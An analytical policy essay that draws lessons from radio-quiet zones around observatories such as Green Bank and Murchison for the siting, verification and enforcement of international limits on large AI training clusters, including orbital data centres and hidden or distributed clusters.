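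*Establishing Special Compute Zones*, by Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, proposes using the same tool, designated zones, to speed up construction in the United States. It argues that training clusters can go wherever power is available. The government could therefore choose places where building is easiest, such as federal land, retired coal plants and areas with existing nuclear power. Each zone would host clusters of at least 5 GW, nearly five times the computing power of the New Carlisle site.

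A federal official would coordinate the programme. The government would move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of suppliers' queues, provide loans for new kinds of power plant and shorten environmental reviews. Fist argues that companies underinvest in security against foreign intelligence services because they fear falling behind their competitors. Offering faster construction in return for stronger security would give them a commercial reason to spend more on it.

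Some of the security measures could later support an international agreement. The government would help track shipments to data centres and screen devices on arrival, and inspectors counting chips would need similar records. A few very large sites would also be easier to inspect than hundreds of smaller ones.

However, the zones would be voluntary, so the proposal would not confine clusters to them. A company could still build elsewhere without accepting the security conditions. The proposal would also increase the total amount of computing, as it is intended to. Confining large clusters to the zones would require a separate law against building them elsewhere. Companies that had already invested in the zones might support such a law because it would hold back their competitors.

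Faster approval could also make clusters harder for outsiders to monitor. Fist proposes using legal protections for classified information to shield projects from court challenges, and using emergency powers to avoid the usual environmental review. The public learned about the Tucker County project from a routine permit notice. If special zones bypassed such notices, other governments and independent researchers would lose an easy source of evidence about what companies were building.

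### Data centres in orbit

Radio regulators have little control over where companies build data centres on land, but they can stop one from operating in space. A satellite needs radio links to receive commands and report its condition, and its operator needs a government licence to use them. The government must also register the frequencies with the ITU. The regulator therefore learns the orbits and number of satellites in a planned orbital cluster before the cluster can operate legally.

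In January 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres, at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km. Fewer than 20,000 working satellites were in orbit at the time. The proposed satellites would exchange most of their data over laser links, which do not require a radio licence.

Lasers weaken the FCC's control over computing on satellites. The FCC could refuse the radio frequencies needed to operate the satellites safely, but limiting radio bandwidth would not limit the data that the chips exchange by laser. The FCC also has no established rule on how much AI computing a satellite may do, and it would probably need new authority from Congress to impose a limit through licences. An operator could then look for a licence in a more permissive country, so an international agreement would have to bind every government that licenses satellites.

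Licences can carry conditions. When the FCC approved part of SpaceX's second-generation Starlink network in 2022, it required the company to work with the National Science Foundation to protect astronomy. A licence for an orbital data centre could require the operator to report the number and type of chips on each satellite.

Astronomers object to very large satellite networks partly because satellites reflect sunlight and leave bright streaks across telescope images. Satellites in higher orbits stay in sunlight for longer after dusk, so they can disrupt observations for more of the night. Radio astronomers also worry about unintentional emissions. LOFAR, a radio telescope centred in the Netherlands, has detected noise from the electronics on Starlink satellites at frequencies far from those the satellites use to communicate. A satellite full of AI chips could also emit such noise, and hills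 would not shield the telescope from it.

An orbital cluster would be hard to hide because other countries can track satellites with radar and telescopes. But after launch, inspectors could not visit it to check for undeclared chips or covert links, or to add network taps. They would have to inspect the satellites on the ground, seal them and watch them until launch.

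## Why zones are hard to enforce

Governments have run radio-quiet zones for nearly 70 years and have learned how they fail. Household devices spread into the zones, industries and residents push for looser limits, computer models give inaccurate estimates of how far signals travel, and very few people check for violations. A zone for AI clusters would probably have all of these problems. Its enforcers would also have to deal with owners who hide their equipment, and some of those owners may be governments.

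### Devices that need no licence

The Green Bank Elementary and Middle School stands next to the observatory and had no Wi-Fi until the 2025–26 school year. The observatory's engineers then advised the school on setting up routers at 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency. The telescopes also observe at this frequency, so astronomers are giving up some of those observations during school hours. The school is supposed to switch the routers off at the end of each day.

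Because the school had Wi-Fi, the observatory soon accepted 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi for all residents within ten miles, who previously could not have any. Green Bank Observatory describes this as a change in the "interpretation and enforcement" of the state's radio law, which shows that a zone can weaken without a change to the law itself.

ITU sees no clear solution to interference from Wi-Fi routers, cordless phones and wireless speakers in homes and businesses near an observatory. In the inner part of Australia's Murchison zone, the user of such a device breaches its licence once they are told that it is disturbing the telescopes. CSIRO has rarely had to make anyone switch off a device, but hardly anyone lives there.

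St Andrew's, a housing development and golf course dating from 1974, is 1 km north of the observatory near Penticton, Canada, with little high ground in between. It has 96 houses and approval for 150. A contract between the developer and the local government restricts the kinds of equipment that were known to cause interference at the time. Microwave ovens, cordless phones and wireless networks have since become common in homes, and ITU reports that trying to control household electronics proved "politically counterproductive". The contract is still in force, and work to modernise it has begun.

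Controlling land has worked better at Penticton than controlling devices. Canada's National Research Council acquired the farmland around the observatory, and conservation groups acquired more nearby. Together they keep nearly 70 square kilometres free of development.

A large AI cluster is much easier to regulate than a town full of routers, but radio transmitters were also easy to regulate in the mid-20th century, when governments and large companies operated most of them. The general public now operates most transmitters, and powerful computing could spread in the same way. Baker and colleagues expect violations of an AI agreement to become easier as manufacturers produce more and better chips and algorithms need less computing. Their proposals cover only clusters with thousands of advanced chips, partly because a much lower threshold could mean inspecting consumer hardware. If an agreement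 kept lowering its threshold to keep up with these changes, inspectors might eventually meet the same resistance as the officials at Penticton.

### Pressure for looser limits

In April 2005, Australia's regulator stopped issuing most new transmitter licences within 150 km of the Murchison site for frequencies from 100 to 230 MHz, and within 100 km for higher ones. In 2014, it cut both distances to 70 km because the government was worried about the restrictions' effect on some major mining projects. The restricted area shrank by 78% at the lower frequencies and 51% at the higher ones. The change came before construction began on the Square Kilometre Array, one of the telescopes the zone was meant to protect.

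Licence applicants on the land the regulator released must still consult CSIRO, and the regulator can refuse a licence. But the 2014 rules also allowed for transmitters that might have to exceed the normal limit so that industry could operate. For those transmitters, the fallback is the looser limit that applies across the central 50 km.

In the US National Radio Quiet Zone, pressure to change the rules came from emergency services. In *Quiet Zone Restrictions Affecting Public Safety Communications* (2024), published by the local news site HardyLive, Smoot reports that a radio tower serving Circleville, West Virginia, may transmit at only 0.3 watts, but could use 100 watts without the zone. Such limits force counties to build more towers. Smoot also reports that by October 2024, ten West Virginia counties had asked for changes through resolutions and letters.

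The two sides disagreed about the cause of the problem. Green Bank Observatory's *Safety is our top priority, Quiet Zone Officials Come Together* points out that phone companies decide where to put transmitters for commercial reasons. It also argues that Pendleton County had concentrated on mobile phone towers when emergency crews needed lower-frequency radio. The authorities had allowed some use of the VHF band, but the state's emergency network was built for the higher-frequency UHF band. Switching to VHF would require new hilltop equipment and new radios for crews. Pendleton's emergency coordinator, Rick Gillespie, wanted the federal government to pay for the change.

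The National Science Foundation and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the protected station at Sugar Grove, commissioned an engineering study. *New Federal Study Finds a Path to Better Emergency Radio Coverage* (Russell, 2026) reports that handheld radios work in only 49% of Pendleton County and 13% of Pocahontas County, compared with a national standard of 95%. The study concludes that well-placed towers, dual-band radios and more use of VHF could reach 95% without harming either protected site. It also finds that some of the difficulties are common in other rugged, thinly populated counties. The zone has survived the dispute so far, but the solution depends on funding for the towers and radios.

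A siting zone for AI would face much greater financial pressure, because a county that lost a multi-billion-dollar project like West Virginia's Monarch campus would have a strong reason to seek an exception. A device ban around a cluster would cost less, but it could burden neighbours who have nothing to do with AI. The dispute in West Virginia suggests that governments should provide approved radios or wired connections before such a ban takes effect, rather than after years of complaints.

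### Models that overestimate the protection

The hills around Penticton block much less interference than computer models predict. For a site in the middle of a housing development, the Longley-Rice model predicted a signal loss of 170 dB, but engineers measured 153 dB, so about 50 times as much power reached the observatory as predicted. At the site with the largest error, the predicted loss was 165 dB and the measured loss was 129 dB. A zone boundary based on such a model could be much too close to the telescope.

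The commercial program Predict usually comes within 10 dB of measurements in towns and gently hilly country. ITU attributes the larger errors at Penticton to the rough terrain. This is a problem for observatories in general, since many rely on rough terrain to block interference.

Green Bank's staff use a modified version of the Longley-Rice radio propagation model. The recent federal study found that newer modelling tools could allow modest improvements in emergency coverage, which suggests that some of the zone's restrictions are stricter than necessary. A model could be too strict in some valleys and too lenient in others, and only measurements would show where.

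The boundary can also be in the wrong place. NRAO's *Spectrum Management Bi-Annual Report* (2026) describes an attempt to trace television signals that were interfering with a telescope at Green Bank. The strongest probably came from stations just outside the zone, and others from as far away as Ohio and Pennsylvania. The zone is a rectangle of latitude and longitude, so its edges don't follow the hills that determine where signals travel.

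Errors like these would also matter for a sealed cluster, because a covert link can send data faster when more power escapes. If an enclosure provided 17 dB less protection than its designers calculated, a 5-kilobit-per-second leak would become about 250 kilobits per second. Sending a 70-gigabyte model would then take 26 days instead of more than three years. The verifier would have to test each finished enclosure with a real transmitter and repeat the test after major repairs.

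### Too few people to check

According to ITU's 2021 figures, one full-time employee reviewed applications for the zone around Green Bank, which covered at least 2,000 facilities a year, or about eight every working day. The observatory bears most of the cost of running the zone, including monitoring the radio environment and tracing new interference.

The office has since hired an assistant for reviews and site inspections, which gives the manager time to work with counties on safety (De Pree 2026, *NRAO Spectrum Management Update*). The office also handles zones in Puerto Rico and New Mexico.

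The office's workload has also grown. Applications reached a monthly record in December 2025 and stayed exceptionally high for the next two months. By spring 2026, the office had received 521 applications so far that financial year. It had approved about 75% and was waiting for more engineering information on the rest. Most applications were for upgrades to mobile networks, according to NRAO.

Outdated rules can slow enforcement. Canadian officials based the Penticton zone on the radio technology of the 1970s, so each licence request needed its own study.

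An office that registered only large AI clusters would have far fewer sites to review. But it would have to deal with upgrades, since an operator can replace the chips in a building many times. Each review would require people who understand chips, networks and power systems, and AI companies could pay those people more.

The office would also need inspectors. Green Bank can rely mainly on paperwork because most applicants have little reason to lie about a mobile phone mast. If an AI company or government might file a false declaration, someone has to visit the site. By Parshall's figures, searching for even one hidden cluster of 2,048 chips could take about 330 visits a year.

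### Clusters outside the zone

Unlike a distant radio transmitter, whose signal is too weak to disturb a quiet zone, an AI cluster matters wherever it is. Inspectors could therefore monitor every declared cluster perfectly and still miss a violation at an undeclared one.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared clusters but only 30% of hidden clusters. A cheater would build a hidden cluster, so the overall chance of catching a deliberate violation would be about 30%. Better seals and device bans at declared sites would not change that figure.

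Information from people could help because it does not depend on heat, radio noise or a boundary on a map. Baker and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using intelligence agencies. If 100 people knew about a hidden cluster and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report. But a government could choose loyal staff and threaten them, so their decisions would not be independent and the true chance could be much lower.

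### Training across many sites

Any rule based on location is harder to enforce when a training run is spread over many buildings. If each building is below the legal limit, an inspector who finds one can prove a violation only by showing that it was working with the others.

The main technical obstacle to training across distant sites is communication. At 10 gigabits per second, sending 70 gigabytes between two sites takes about 56 seconds. Chips in an ordinary cluster exchange results about once a second, so sites linked at that speed could not keep up. If they exchanged data only once an hour, the transfer would take less than 2% of the time, but it would then be difficult to find a training method that works well with such long gaps between exchanges.

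Running a finished model is easier to spread across many buildings than training one, because separate copies can answer different users without exchanging data. A zone that limited the size of each building would therefore do little to limit how many people could use a model.

Baker and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting all the chips that one organisation controls, so the rule would still apply if the owner divided a cluster among 20 towns. But inspectors would need to track chips and their owners instead of checking large buildings, and an owner could try to conceal its control by spreading chips across several companies. Owners could also combine a small hidden cluster with a small amount of undeclared work at a registered site. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each type of violation at half the overall limit, so that two violations below the threshold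 could not together exceed the limit.

More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding each of five sites, they would have a 67% chance of finding at least one. Finding one helps only if the law makes an unregistered site of that size a violation in itself, or if the site contains evidence that leads to the others.

### Governments that own the clusters

If the FCC and the Green Bank observatory agree that a nearby transmitter is causing interference, its owner can appeal but cannot overrule them. A government that owns an AI cluster may also control the regulator, the police and the courts that would have to act against it.

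Private ownership only partly solves the problem, since a government might secretly support a company's violation or decide not to look for one. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring each government to report violations on its own territory. A government should usually be able to discover violations before foreign inspectors do, so failing to report one would be evidence that it was involved, though not proof, because the company might have deceived its government too.

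Countries outside the agreement would create another gap. A company could rent computing power there without building anything, so every country with large clusters would need to take part. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep advanced chips in countries that cooperate. Keeping chips out of other countries would become harder if more of them learned to make their own.

### Secrecy and jamming

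The technical details that applicants send to Green Bank are rarely valuable secrets, whereas an AI company's most valuable assets include its model weights and training methods. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips, and where, to be less sensitive than information about what the chips are doing. A siting rule needs only information about ownership and location, so it may be easier to accept than full monitoring.

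Even locations can be sensitive, because an enemy could use them to plan an attack. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Governments might accept a similar exchange for AI clusters, though perhaps not for those they use for intelligence work.

Secrecy already affects the American quiet zone. The ITU's guide lists Green Bank's limits in full, but says only that other users of the zone may have their own requirements. Residents can compare a proposed tower with Green Bank's limits, but the guide gives none for the NSA's station at Sugar Grove. An AI agreement with secret limits would be harder to defend to the people who had to follow them.

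Jamming, which means blocking radio signals with noise, could be used to stop covert links. Across a whole site, however, it could also disrupt neighbours' phones and emergency radios and drown out signals that the verifier wants to detect. MIRI's design uses jamming only inside metal enclosures.

Radio law also limits jamming. Australia requires every transmitter to have a licence, and the general licences that cover household devices forbid interference with licensed users. In the United States, the FCC could have a jammer switched off for causing interference. A verifier would therefore probably need permission from the host government, which might be the party under suspicion. Jamming also would not block data carried on memory cards or through optical fibres.

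### No international enforcer

When a dispute over Green Bank reaches the federal authorities, they can refuse a licence. No authority has equivalent power over disputes between countries. If radio signals from one country interfere with another's, the ITU's radio bureau can help the two governments resolve the problem when they ask, but it cannot order a transmitter to shut down.

At an ITU meeting in March 2026, a single member state blocked a technical document on calculating satellite interference with telescopes, according to NRAO. Negotiators drafting rules for AI inspections could face the same problem if every change required unanimous agreement.

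Nuclear agreements separate inspection from punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries comply and reports apparent violations to governments, mainly through the United Nations Security Council. Baker and colleagues expect AI agreements to work similarly. Governments could respond to a serious violation with sanctions, export controls or military action, or they could stop following the agreement. All of these options would hurt the countries that used them, so a country that cheated might reasonably doubt that anyone would act.

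When evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and then demand more intrusive checks at the site. If doubts remained, it could impose partial penalties or demand that the cluster pause temporarily. This process would give honest operators time to explain a fault, but a dishonest operator could use that time to finish its work.

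### Negotiated fixes

Interference problems can sometimes be solved even where legal powers are weak. The Very Large Array, a radio telescope in New Mexico, is in a coordination zone where cooperation is voluntary. On 25 January 2026, a nearby mobile phone tower began transmitting at new frequencies, including some around 2.1 GHz that overlap with one of the telescope's most-used observing bands. The signals overloaded receivers on the closest antennas, and the National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) suspended most regular observations in that band.

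NRAO's *Saving the Quiet Sky* describes how the two sides found a solution. Over two days, they switched parts of the tower on and off while the telescope observed known radio sources. The part pointing at the centre of the telescope caused most of the interference. On 24 April, the phone company stopped using the new 2.1 GHz service in the two directions facing the telescope and kept it in the third. Normal observing resumed on 6 May, though the two closest antennas may still have minor problems.

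The company gave up only part of one service, so it lost relatively little by agreeing. But the fix came more than three months after the interference began, even though NRAO had known about the planned upgrade since early 2025. A delay like that is acceptable for most astronomy, but a large part of a training run could be completed in that time.

Quiet zones have no power over satellites, but NRAO has also reached an arrangement with SpaceX. Its telescopes automatically report where they are pointing and which frequencies they are using. When a Starlink satellite is about to pass close to where a telescope is pointing, it aims its beams elsewhere, typically 180 km away. If it will pass even closer, it briefly stops forming beams.

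SpaceX sends NRAO a record of these actions every three days, and astronomers can compare it with the telescope's own data. In tests, sharp drops in signal strength matched the times SpaceX reported. The arrangement resembles a small verification system in which one side declares its actions and the other measures them independently. It works well partly because a satellite that failed to cooperate would show up clearly in the telescope's data.

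An AI company might be willing to fix an unsealed cable or a missing record. It would have much less reason to negotiate over a secret training run that it expected to bring a large advantage. Negotiation is therefore most useful for mistakes and disagreements at declared clusters. These would probably make up most of an inspector's daily work.

### Detection in time to respond

An AI agreement could succeed without preventing every violation if other governments discovered serious ones early enough to act. Whether they did would depend on how long the forbidden work takes, how likely inspectors are to notice it each month, and how long governments need to respond.

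Faster training can make the agreement much weaker even if inspectors are no worse at their jobs. Suppose a training run takes six months, inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering it each month, and governments need two months to act. Inspectors must discover it within the first four months, and they have a 59% chance of doing so. If better chips and algorithms cut the run to three months, inspectors have only the first month to discover it, and their chance falls to 20%.

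Governments could recover some of that time by agreeing on the response in advance. If they needed only two weeks to act, inspectors would have two and a half months to discover the shorter run, and their chance of finding it in time would rise to about 43%. The agreement could set deadlines for answering questions and admitting inspectors, and treat a missed deadline as a violation. Without deadlines, a dispute can last for years, as it did for six years over the purpose of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

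At the Pushchino observatory in Russia, interference limits observing to between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the frequency, but astronomers can often work around an imperfect zone by repeating spoiled observations later. If a verifier missed a training run, however, the model would already exist, and its owner could copy it to other sites.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular level of AI capability forever, because the computing it requires will keep getting cheaper. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments could understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. They suggest that governments needing more time to prepare could limit the manufacture and purchase of AI chips, though at considerable cost.
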